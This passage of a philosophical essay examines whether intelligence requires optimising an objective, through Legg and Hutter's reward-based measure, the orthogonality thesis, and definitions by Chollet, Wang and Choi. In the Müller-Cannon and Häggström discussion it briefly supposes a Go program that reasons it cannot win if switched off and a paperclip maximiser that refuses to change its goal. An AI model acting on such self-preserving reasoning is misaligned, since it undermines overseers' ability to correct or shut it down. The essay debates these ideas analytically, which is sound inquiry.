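# Whether intelligence requires optimising an objective

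## What the claim says and what it is confused with

Researchers disagree about whether a mind has to pursue something to be intelligent. In one tradition, common in artificial intelligence (AI) and decision theory, intelligence is success at achieving goals, so a mind that pursued nothing would have no intelligence. In another, intelligence is the ability to understand, learn and predict, and a mind could have that ability without wanting any outcome.

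A hypothetical mind can answer every question about the weather, including whether it will rain in Lisbon on Thursday, why a storm stalled over the coast, and what a sea two degrees warmer would do to the monsoon, but it has no preference between rain and sunshine. A chess program, by contrast, looks several moves ahead and plays whichever move gives it the best chance of winning. People would ordinarily say that the program wants to win. Those in the goal-achieving tradition can easily count the chess program as intelligent, but they must either deny that the weather mind is intelligent or find a goal in it, such as answering correctly. Those in the other tradition consider the weather mind clearly intelligent and think the chess program combines intelligence with a preference.

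### Terms

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) finds that no definition proposed so far has won wide agreement. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition, roughly the ability to understand and learn well and to form judgments by reasoning, is adequate as a starting point. Chen fairly objects that "understand" and "learn well" are imprecise, but the definition has the merit of leaving out goals, so it doesn't make them essential to intelligence by stipulation. A person who thinks goals are essential can still accept it and then argue that nothing could understand, learn or reason without pursuing something.

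Part of the dispute may still be about what "intelligence" means. Chen borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who concluded that people in a similar dispute over "probability" were using the word for two separate ideas, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. "Intelligence" may likewise cover both skill at getting things done and skill at working things out. That would still leave the substantive question of whether something that pursues no objective can be skilled at working things out.

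An objective is a ranking or scoring of outcomes that someone or something uses to choose among options. In ordinary cases, "goal" means the same thing. An objective need not be written down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that many goals are vague and that some are never stated explicitly, so observers have to infer them from behaviour. Optimising means choosing an option because it scores higher on an objective.

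An agent is a system that receives information and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Its policy is the rule that gives its action for every possible history of observations. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) contrasts acting in an environment with "just passively pondering upon observations", which nearly describes the weather mind.

"Constitutive" means part of what something is. Hydrogen is constitutive of water, but clouds are only a usual source of water, and fish are only usually found with it.

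### Whose objective it is

A chess program can be scored in three different ways. Suppose its designers adjusted it over millions of practice games to increase the number it won. The number of wins was its training objective, the score that a learning process uses to adjust a system. During a match, the finished program estimates its chance of winning from each position it can reach and plays towards the best one. Winning is therefore also its pursued objective, an objective that a system itself uses when it chooses, or that its organisation serves. A spectator may rate the program by how entertaining its games are. Her rating is a standard of assessment, a score that an outside judge uses to decide how well a system did. The program may do well or badly on that standard without pursuing it.

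The weather mind may have no pursued objective. Engineers could build a modest version by adjusting a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many tunable numbers, until its forecasts came close to past records. The training objective would be to shrink the squared gap between forecast and record. After training, the network turns this morning's readings into a forecast for tomorrow by fixed arithmetic. It cannot use the gap, because nobody has measured tomorrow's temperature yet, and it does not compare candidate forecasts to see which would score best. Somebody could still argue that accuracy is the network's goal because its whole organisation serves accuracy, but the training history alone is not enough to show this.

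An agent can also be assessed by a standard that it does not pursue as an objective. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter propose scoring an agent's intelligence by the reward it collects across many environments. They count any policy as an agent, however it arrives at its actions. In one of their sample environments, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its output, so the best policy is to output 1 every time. A keyboard with its 1 key jammed down would follow that policy perfectly without pursuing anything. It would do poorly in environments that require other outputs, but it would still have a score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure covers agents ranging from the simplest reactive ones to optimal ones.

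A related confusion concerns utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and decision theorists hold that a rational agent maximises the expected value of that number. In an online discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one commenter complains that people confuse the claim that an observer can describe every agent as maximising some utility function with the claim that the agent has a utility function as one of its components. The jammed key might fit the description, but it plainly has no such component.

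### Four claims that sound alike

With these distinctions in hand, "intelligence requires an objective" splits into at least four claims.

| Name | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive claim | Nothing is intelligent unless it pursues an objective. | One intelligent thing that pursues none. |
| Measurement claim | Nobody can measure intelligence except against some objective, perhaps the judge's own. | A way of ranking minds that relies on no view of what counts as doing well. |
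| Origin claim | Intelligence arises only through a process that optimises something. | An intelligent thing with no such process in its history. |
| Advantage claim | Pursuing goals makes a system more intelligent. | Evidence that systems understand no more once they have goals. |

The dispute between the two traditions is over the constitutive claim. Each of the others could be true while it was false.

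Suppose one forecaster gets 90 of 100 temperature questions right but only 60 of 100 questions about rain, while a rival gets 70 and 85. An electricity grid operator, who needs to predict demand for heating, prefers the first forecaster, while a farmer waiting for rain prefers the rival. As the measurement claim implies, neither forecaster is better overall until somebody decides how much each kind of answer matters. But the grid operator and the farmer make that decision, and the forecasters themselves need not care about anything.

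*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) gives a general reason to expect this. It argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines or measures it brings in a view about which behaviour is desirable. If this is right, the measurement claim holds, but it is a claim about the people doing the measuring.

Legg and Hutter come close to treating a claim about how intelligence is measured as a claim about what it is. They observe that psychologists tie intelligence to success, and they infer that an intelligent agent must have some objective to succeed at. They then concede that perhaps "we could consider an agent intelligent, in an abstract sense", even if it had no objective, but they set the case aside because such intelligence would have no observable consequences. That reason concerns what a test can detect,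 and an ability can exist undetected. A strong swimmer sitting on a train can still swim, though nothing shows it. The weather mind doesn't even raise this problem, since anyone can check its answers.

The known cases largely support the origin claim, since natural selection shaped animal brains and training shaped the AI systems now in use. For living things, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even if this is true of every animal, it explains how needs guided their learning but leaves open whether they would lose the knowledge if they no longer had those needs.

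The finished weather network shows the difference between how a system came about and what it is now, because the optimisation that produced it has stopped. Suppose that a faulty disk, by chance, filled itself with exactly the same numbers without any training. This accidental copy would make the same forecasts. Anyone who calls the trained network intelligent but not the copy must hold that intelligence depends on a system's history as well as on what it can do. The origin claim is more plausible as a claim about how intelligence arises in practice, and on that reading it does not specify what a finished mind must contain.

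The advantage claim is that goals make a mind more intelligent. A medical student who badly wants to qualify, for example, will read more, notice gaps in her knowledge and practise until they close. Goals may help most minds in this way. But if goals raise a mind's intelligence from 7 to 10 on some scale, it would still score 7 without them, whereas the constitutive claim is true only if it would score zero.

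### Any goal, or a goal at all

Readers who know this subject from writing on AI risk may confuse this claim with the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a machine far more intelligent than any human could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

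Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that the combinations are logically possible, so they could still be unlikely or hard to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that arguments for worrying about AI have relied on stronger versions of the claim, and so overstate the chance of a hostile machine.

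Even the stronger readings concern which goals an intelligent agent will have, not whether it must have one. An agent that could have any goal might still be able to have none. Intelligence might need some goal, as a lump of clay must have some shape, or it might need none, as a jar that can hold any liquid can also be empty. The orthogonality thesis could be true in either case, but the constitutive claim is true only in the first.

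Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not settle whether intelligence requires an objective. It would contradict the constitutive claim if his axis of goals included "no goal" as a setting that could go with any level of intelligence. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) includes such a setting, using the absence of goals as the baseline of its scale of goal complexity. But Bostrom's axis ranges over final goals, and having none is not a final goal. His account of intelligence does not settle the question either. He uses the word for instrumental reasoning, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Planning seems to need an end, at least a hypothetical one, but prediction may not, and his thesis does not depend on whether skill at prediction could exist alone.

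The two questions are easily confused. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) credits Bostrom with the point that intelligence and final goals are "logically independent", but it also describes intelligence as accepting a goal and optimising within it. Complete independence would allow intelligence without a goal, which contradicts that description. The two statements are consistent only if "independent" means that intelligence does not determine which goal a system has.

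### Instrumental and general intelligence

The orthogonality thesis is also a premise in a well-known argument about AI risk, where the word "intelligence" causes a different problem. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs the argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could end the human species.

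Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that each reading uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The premise about losing control relies on general intelligence, the full range of human cognitive abilities carried further, including the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. The orthogonality premise relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

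They also doubt that any single meaning would repair the argument. A vastly improved program for the board game Go, for example, could endanger people only if it could reason beyond the board and realise, say, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. They argue that a system able to step back that far should be able to step back further and realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first realisation but exclude the second.

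A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* makes the obvious reply that a system can consider a thought without being moved by it. The mathematician Häggström (2021) develops this reply in detail in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* and concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine with the goal of making paperclips could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge the answer by the number of paperclips. By that criterion, changing goals is nearly always a mistake.

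Häggström allows for special cases. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the paperclip maker adopted a new goal, and promise a mountain of paperclips if it did. Even then, the paperclip maker's reason for adopting the new goal would be that doing so served the old one.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the machine can be capable of thinking a thought and still have no reason to act on it. But Häggström leaves open some questions about moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's goals. If such facts could also motivate anyone who understood them, a sufficiently intelligent machine might change its behaviour.

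Most of this exchange is about whether a machine that already has a goal would keep it on reflection. But Häggström also writes that he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that would not serve one goal or another, and he proposes to view all intelligence as instrumental. This is not enough to support the constitutive claim, because an ability that could serve many goals may currently serve none. Müller and Cannon briefly consider a machine with no motivation at all, and they note that the argument for risk would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would threaten anyone, but they answer neither question.

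## Definitions of intelligence with a goal and without one

The best-known definition of intelligence in terms of goals comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck. A chess grandmaster who breaks both arms cannot move the pieces, but she can still work out the winning move, so by McCarthy's definition she is as intelligent as before.

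Other founders of the field also included goals in their definitions. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1976 described intelligent action as behaviour that suits "the ends of the system" and adapts to the demands of its environment.

McCarthy's wording alone does not imply that an intelligent mind must have goals, because an ability can exist unused. The constitutive claim also requires that the ability cannot exist in a mind with no goals of its own. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward), makes this further claim. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" and that anything without goals is "just a behaving system".

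His reason is that without a goal nothing counts as better or worse, so no action is right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. But in the same interview he describes a check that involves no reward, in which a system that models the world compares its predictions with what happens. He also says that animals have basic learning processes for prediction as well as for trial-and-error control, and that the problem of intelligence is to understand your world.

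Sutton denies that accurate prediction is itself a goal. So on his account, a system that only predicted could be right or wrong about its world, and could come to understand some of it, but would not be intelligent. That last step follows only from the definition of intelligence, not from the argument about being right or wrong about the world.

According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton asked in a 2016 note whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. He borrowed an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when an observer understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. The resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while the technician who repairs it does best to think about its parts. If goals depend on the observer and intelligence depends on goals, then intelligence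 also depends partly on the observer, which is hard to reconcile with calling a goal the essence of intelligence.

Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which report how people use a word, from working definitions, which researchers adopt to say what they are trying to build. McCarthy's is a good working definition for someone who wants to build agents, but that is no evidence that a mind without goals would lack what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

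### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the goal-achieving idea a mathematical form. They took a number of informal definitions by experts, picked out the essential features and formalised them. In words, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. The formula is:

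Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π stands for the agent, or more exactly its policy, and Υ(π) is its intelligence score. Each μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward after any history of events. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Σ means adding up the results over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within fixed limits.

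K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count for more. This follows Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. In the programming language used, no program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

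In an example with two environments, one has a shortest program of 2 bits and a weight of 1/4, and the other has a shortest program of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the more complex one, so its weighted score is 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25. Agent B earns 0.5 and 0.8, so its score is 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.225. Agent A is rated more intelligent, although B has the higher unweighted average, 0.65 against 0.55.

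If the two weights changed places, B would win, 0.2625 to 0.1625. A different reference computer could swap them, because the choice of computer determines which environment has the shorter program. Critics have called the measure subjective for that reason. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this dependence on the computer could be useful, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, a judge who cared about chess could choose a computer on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs.

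The formula covers a wide range of environments but a narrow range of goals, because in every environment an agent does well only by collecting reward. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Quarel and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under some weak technical conditions, any measure that averages performance in this way equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor. In the toy case, that environment can be a lottery that puts the agent in the simpler environment with probability 1/4, in the more complex one with probability 1/8, and otherwise in a room where nothing happens. Agent A can expect to earn 0.25 from this lottery and B can expect 0.225, which are exactly their intelligence scores.

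Some supporters of the general idea think it needs a correction for resources. For example, *playing taboo with intelligence* proposes dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. It gives the example of receiving ten billion dollars from Bill Gates, which would make it much easier to achieve goals in many environments but would not make anyone cleverer. This is a fair objection to the verbal definition, but it is less of a problem for the formula, where every agent meets the same environments from the same starting position.

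The formula ignores how much computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this in a passage that Wang quotes, arguing that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people do not usually admire a person who solves a problem by checking every possibility. Wang seems right about ordinary usage, but a score divided by the resources used would still measure how well an agent achieves goals.

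### An agent that avoids reward

A machine that was very good at losing would be a hard case for this measure. Alexander and Hutter show how to describe such a machine mathematically. The original measure used rewards from 0 to 1, but they also allow punishments, so rewards run from −1 to 1. They then pair each environment with a twin in which every reward has the opposite sign. They also pair each agent with a mirrored version, which acts as the original would have if every reward so far had had the opposite sign.

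For example, suppose an agent faces two levers. In one environment, the left lever gives a reward and the right lever gives a penalty. In the twin environment, the two are swapped. A sensible reward seeker tries the left lever first, stays with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches to the right. It earns 0.8 in the first environment but only 0.6 in the second, because there it loses a little before it switches.

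The mirrored agent also starts with the left lever. If that lever pays, the agent responds as the seeker would to a loss and moves to the costly right lever. If the left lever costs, the agent stays with it. The results below give each environment a weight of 1/4.

| Agent | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Mirrored agent | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.35 |

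Alexander and Hutter prove that the mirrored version of any agent scores exactly the negative of the original. The proof requires each environment to have the same weight as its twin with reversed rewards, which is not true on every reference computer. But they show how to build a suitable one by starting every program with a keyword that marks its rewards as normal or reversed. The shortest programs for an environment and its twin are then equally long, so the two have equal weight.

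The two lever-pullers do the same computation apart from one change of sign. Both try a lever, register the result and use it to decide what to do next. If intelligence is skill at working things out, they should be almost equally intelligent, yet one has a positive score and the other a negative one.

Alexander and Hutter compare the mirrored agent to somebody who gets every question wrong on a true-false test. With 20 questions, someone guessing would do that about once in a million attempts, so anyone who does it almost certainly knows the answers. They therefore consider ignoring the minus sign, which would give both lever-pullers 0.35. They decline to say which score is better. They think the plain score measures performance, while the score without its sign measures an agent's ability to push rewards consistently in one direction, up or down.

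Ignoring the sign of the score still misses some competent agents. Alexander and colleagues show how to combine agents into a mixture whose score is the weighted average of their scores. A mixture that behaves as the reward seeker in half its runs and as the mirrored version in the other half would score (0.35 − 0.35) / 2 = 0, with or without the sign, even though it would pull levers competently in every run.

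The keyboard with the jammed key would also score zero on this version of the measure. Alexander and Hutter prove that every agent that ignores rewards does, because whatever it gains by luck in one environment it loses in the twin. The weather mind would score zero too, because its answers depend on readings of the atmosphere and never on rewards. For every environment that rewards accurate forecasts, an equally weighted one penalises them. The measure therefore gives the same score to a mind that understands the monsoon and a broken keyboard, so it misses something that most people would call intelligence.

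The measure still works as a measure of success at collecting reward. The mirrored agent is bad at that, and an engineer who rewarded it for useful work would get the opposite. But Alexander and Hutter point out that anyone who knew the score was negative could get the full benefit of the agent's existing ability by flipping the rewards before they reached it. Knowing the sign of the score may be hard, because on some reference computers no general procedure can find it. The better conclusion is that the measure combines an agent's competence with the direction in which the agent applies it.

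The mirrored agent shows that an agent can be intelligent without pursuing the reward that the judge has in mind. It does not show that intelligence needs no objective, because the agent is still trying to lose.

### Judging an agent by its own goal

A natural fix is to work out what the agent is trying to do and score it on that, so that it isn't penalised for failing at a goal it doesn't have. An observer who watched the mirrored agent for a while would infer that it was trying to lose and would score it highly for losing.

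Behaviour alone rarely identifies a goal. If an agent at a fork always turns left, an observer can infer that it values the left-hand outcome at least as much as the right-hand one, but not how strong the preference is, or whether it wants that outcome for its own sake or as a step towards something else. With enough freedom to invent goals, the observer can also credit anything with perfect success, even a stone, by assigning it the goal of staying where it is. This repair therefore needs an independent test of whether a system has a goal.

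Another way to repair the definition is to leave the final goal unnamed. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make postage stamps would both need electricity, materials and knowledge of how factories work. These are convergent instrumental goals, meaning they are useful for almost any final goal. One could call an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them across many environments. The remaining differences between equally intelligent agents might look like differences in final goals, but they need not. For example, it is hard to say what a mouse's final goal is, and its brain may not contain one that anybody could identify.

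This would raise the score of many agents that Legg and Hutter's formula rates unfairly low, but it has biases of its own. An impatient agent would gather less than a patient one with the same abilities. An agent whose only goal was to cease to exist as soon as possible would gather almost nothing, however ingeniously it pursued that goal. The weather mind, which collects neither money nor electricity, would score no higher than before. Under both repairs, the score no longer depends on the judge's favourite goal, but it depends more on the agent having some goal.

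### Ability, learning and adaptation

Ordinary intelligence tests give little weight to a person's goals. Test-takers continue a series of shapes or explain a word, but the tests don't measure how well they run their lives. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that the tests therefore miss rationality, which includes choosing well given one's own goals.

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported seven studies in which many common errors of judgment were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. For example, the more able participants were as prone as the rest to the sunk-cost effect, in which somebody sits through a dull film because she has paid for the ticket. Other errors, such as preferring eight chances in a hundred to one chance in ten, did correlate with ability.

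These results count against equating test intelligence with success at one's own goals. They don't show that intelligence can exist without goals, because all the participants had goals. A follower of McCarthy could also argue from the same evidence that ignoring sunk costs is part of the computation needed to achieve goals, and that the standard tests therefore measure intelligence incompletely.

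Test scores raise a further problem for machines, because engineers can train a machine for the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He proposed to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before.

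Under Chollet's definition, if two players start with no relevant knowledge of a card game and reach the same standard, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000, the faster learner is the more intelligent. A program that came with the best strategy installed would not count as more intelligent for using it. The definition refers to tasks and to success at them, but it does not require the learner to care about the game.

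Wang also puts learning at the centre. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings when it has too little knowledge, time and computing power to solve its problems perfectly. The system has limited processing power and memory. Problems can arrive at any moment, and its answers lose value if they come too late. It also cannot refuse a problem just because it was not prepared for that kind.

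Wang uses "adapt" to mean the attempt, not the result. For example, a shopkeeper orders extra ice cream in June after ten hot Julys in a row, but July turns out cold and she loses money. Her decision was still adaptive in Wang's sense because he judges it by the experience she had when she made it. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, consider only the reward.

Wang's definition oddly implies that the weather network described earlier has no intelligence, however good its forecasts. He describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", and the network's numbers stay fixed once training ends. Its exclusion depends on that fixed ability, not on whether it has a goal. A version that revised its numbers every evening, with limited time and in response to whatever questions people had sent in, would come much closer to qualifying.

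Wang doesn't mention goals in his definition, but a system that satisfied it well would probably have something like an objective. If a system has more questions than it has time to answer, it must leave some waiting. NARS, the reasoning system Wang has built on his definition, gives each task a priority and divides its resources accordingly, and its memory holds goals and desires as well as beliefs. A ranking that determines which task gets attention comes close to being an objective in the sense used here. A system could avoid having one by taking questions strictly in order of arrival, but it would then waste time on trivial questions while urgent ones expired.

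*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, accepts much of his definition but suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, arguing that this would match how people apply the word "intelligent" to animals and human experts. The argument has some merit. In a sufficiently unlucky world, a system could diligently adjust its beliefs for years and never get anything right. It would technically meet Wang's definition, but few people would call it intelligent.

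### Before there is a problem to solve

The definitions so far start with a system that already faces tasks. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that this leaves out the most important part. They say that defining a goal is defining a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, when a system forms or identifies the problems it will solve.

Weinbaum and Veitas's main example of something that Legg and Hutter's definition cannot describe is a mind that is still forming. A baby learning to talk does not start with a clear idea of what talking is for, or even of which sounds are words. The baby has to make sense of a world in which objects, other people and aims are not yet distinct. Weinbaum and Veitas call this process open-ended intelligence. They want to ask what it means to become intelligent instead of what it means to be intelligent.

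They also consider whether a definition could avoid depending on particular goals by appealing to a universal goal that covers them all. They call the idea absurd, because any course of action that served some goals would damage others. This happens in the twin environments, where an agent that always pulls the left lever gains in one exactly what it loses in the other. Legg and Hutter can answer this objection, at least for agents that respond to rewards. The reward seeker does well in both environments because it learns from its first pull which one it is in. But their formula cannot represent an agent that has no reward signal yet and has to settle what will count as a reward.

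If Weinbaum and Veitas are right, intelligence produces goals, so it cannot depend on having clear ones from the start. This is a real challenge to Sutton, but a weaker one to somebody who thinks that every intelligent process must have some goal, however vague or primitive. A baby is hungry, likes company and dislikes loud noises long before she can form the aim of saying "milk". Weinbaum and Veitas could correctly reply that hunger does not determine how she divides the world into objects, but it may still help motivate her to keep trying.

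Weinbaum and Veitas's account is also hard to test. They admit that one can never speak clearly about open-ended intelligence, and they regard this as a consequence of giving up assumptions. Legg and Hutter can at least say which of two agents scores higher in a toy world. Nobody could use open-ended intelligence to rank two babies, or a baby and a machine, without first deciding what makes one way of making sense of the world better than another.

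### Measuring capacity

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines a system's intelligence density as log N / C, a formula that contains no reward. N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, where two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other. C is the length in bits of a complete description of the system. The logarithm is to base 2, so log N is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to N.

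Choi aims to separate knowing from memorising. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is about 700. The logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, so the density is about 0.01. Each new entry adds bits to the table, so the density falls towards zero as the table grows. A program that multiplies by following rules needs no extra instructions to handle longer numbers. A 1,000-bit program has a density of 0.1 if it can give 2^100 independent answers, and a density of 10 if the numbers are long enough to allow 2^10,000. Choi counts a system as knowing a subject when its description stays the same length while the number of its independent outputs grows without limit.

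Choi denies that an electronic circuit that adds numbers of up to a certain length knows addition, even if it is right every time, because a designer who wants it to handle numbers twice as long must supply about twice as many parts. Choi accepts that a short program that adds numbers of any length does know addition, even if the circuit and the program give the same answers to every question asked so far.

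Choi uses the same idea against a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to produce convincing Chinese answers to Chinese questions. Searle concludes that shuffling symbols is not understanding. Choi replies that no finite rulebook could list the answers to every sum a questioner might ask, so it must contain general methods of calculation. In his view, the intelligence is in the rulebook. A rulebook has no goals, so if Choi is right, the constitutive claim is false.

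Taken alone, though, the formula gives too high a score to some trivial programs. A program that repeats whatever anyone types into it is very short, and it can produce an unlimited number of independent outputs if people type in unrelated things, so its density would grow without limit. Choi excludes such cases by requiring the outputs to be correct, and he restricts his claims to subjects where someone can specify what counts as correct. Repeating the input is correct if the request is "repeat after me", but not if it is "what is four times thirty-seven?"

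Chen compares six definitions of intelligence, including IQ scores, reward optimisation, adaptation and learning efficiency. He finds the ability to predict the most promising, but thinks it fails to explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefit. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore treats intelligence as a combination of the ability to predict the future accurately and the ability to benefit from those predictions.

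The weather mind predicts very well, but nothing that happens is good or bad for it. Whether it is intelligent then depends on how the two abilities combine. If it scores 8 for prediction and 0 for benefit, adding the scores gives 8 and multiplying them gives 0, so benefit is essential only if the scores are multiplied. Even then, something can benefit without pursuing anything, as a lawn benefits from rain. So Chen's definition requires that things can go well or badly for an intelligent system, which is less than Sutton requires and more than Choi does.

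### Whose score it is

A defender of the goal-achieving tradition may object that all these definitions assume goals without stating them. Chollet's definition requires tasks that a learner can pass or fail, and Choi's requires correct outputs. Calling an answer correct means that the system ought to have given it, which seems to presuppose that the system's purpose is to give correct answers.

The simplest reply is that the judge supplies the standard, as the grid operator and the farmer did when they ranked the two forecasters. A map of Lisbon can be accurate to within a metre without having accuracy as a goal. Choi makes the judge's role explicit by treating intelligence as always relative to some choice of inputs and outputs, so the same brain would get different scores depending on whether somebody measured its conversation or how its proteins fold.

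The reply needs more support when a definition concerns learning. A learner changes itself, and something must make it change for the better more often than for the worse. The examiner's marks cannot do this if the learner never sees them. So it may seem that the learner needs its own score and must choose changes that raise that score.

Some learning does not require choosing between alternatives. A forecaster who has seen rain on 30 of 100 similar mornings gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. If it rains today, she changes her record to 31 out of 101 and will give about 31 per cent next time. In a steady climate, this rule will bring her forecasts closer to the true frequency over time. A machine could follow it without comparing alternatives or preferring one result to another. It would be a very limited learner, and more flexible learning may well require more, but the example shows that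 improving with experience does not always depend on pursuing an objective.

The map example does not address another version of the objection, which is that a judge must decide what an output is about before marking it correct. If the weather network outputs 14, that is an excellent forecast when read as tomorrow's temperature in degrees but worthless when read as tomorrow's winning lottery number. If judges may read outputs however they like, they can find a reading under which a stone answers every question correctly. A goal would settle which reading is right, because a system trying to forecast temperatures would itself make its output about temperature.

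This is a serious problem for definitions without goals, but definitions with goals share it. An observer who is free to invent goals can also credit the stone with achieving them perfectly. Both kinds of definition need a way to rule out such readings, and Choi's way of counting suggests one. To read the stone as answering questions, a judge would need a codebook that listed the right answer to each question, so the answers would come from the codebook rather than the stone. If the judge had to include the codebook's length in the description of the system, the stone would score no better than a lookup table. To read the network's output, the judge needs only one short instruction, to treat the number as degrees.

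## When a system counts as optimising an objective

Defending the constitutive claim requires a definition of "pursues an objective" that is neither too loose nor too strict. If a system pursues an objective whenever some goal fits what it does, then everything pursues one, even a stone, whose goal could be to stay put, and the claim excludes nothing. A stricter definition would require the system itself to score outcomes and compare its options by that score, but this would exclude a great deal, possibly including much of what people do.

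### Every policy maximises something

The first half of the dilemma has a short proof. Suppose a policy is deterministic, meaning it gives exactly one next action after any history. Give a complete history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy gives at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy produces a history with utility 1 whatever the world does, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a higher utility, so the policy maximises expected utility.

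There are 32 possible strings of 0s and 1s over five steps. For the keyboard with the jammed 1 key, the proof gives 11111 a utility of 1 and the other 31 strings a utility of 0. It defines utility for the weather network in the same way. If the network forecasts 14 degrees and the day reaches 19, the history still has a utility of 1, because utility depends only on whether the network gave the output it was always going to give, and not on whether the forecast was accurate.

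The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses a similar construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, but scores each action, giving 1 if the policy would take it and 0 if it would not. Under this scoring, the policy may not earn the highest total if an action can end the run. Suppose the policy's first action switches the agent off, for a total of 1 point. An agent that deviated once, stayed on and then followed the policy for two actions would earn 2. Scoring whole histories avoids this problem, because a single deviation makes the total 0.

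On this reading, the constitutive claim is true of the weather mind, the keyboard and the stone, so nobody could use it to say that one of them lacks something the others have.

### The argument from coherence

A better-known argument starts from the cost of inconsistent choices. Suppose a diner prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, mushroom to onion, and onion to pineapple, and will pay a penny to swap any slice for one she likes better. A waiter can move her from onion to mushroom, from mushroom to pineapple, and from pineapple back to onion. She then has the slice she started with and three pence less, and the waiter can repeat the same swaps.

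In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument using pizza toppings and wasted taxi rides. Anyone who ranks three toppings consistently avoids such waste. There are six consistent rankings, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another.

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extends this to choices under uncertainty. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles and never ranks gambles in a circle. Suppose also that tiny changes in the odds never make its preferences jump, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which it prefers. Then there is a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

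This argument seems to lead almost directly to the constitutive claim. An intelligent diner would notice the missing pence and stop paying. If intelligent agents cannot be exploited in this way, they behave as though they maximise expected utility, and that sounds like having an objective.

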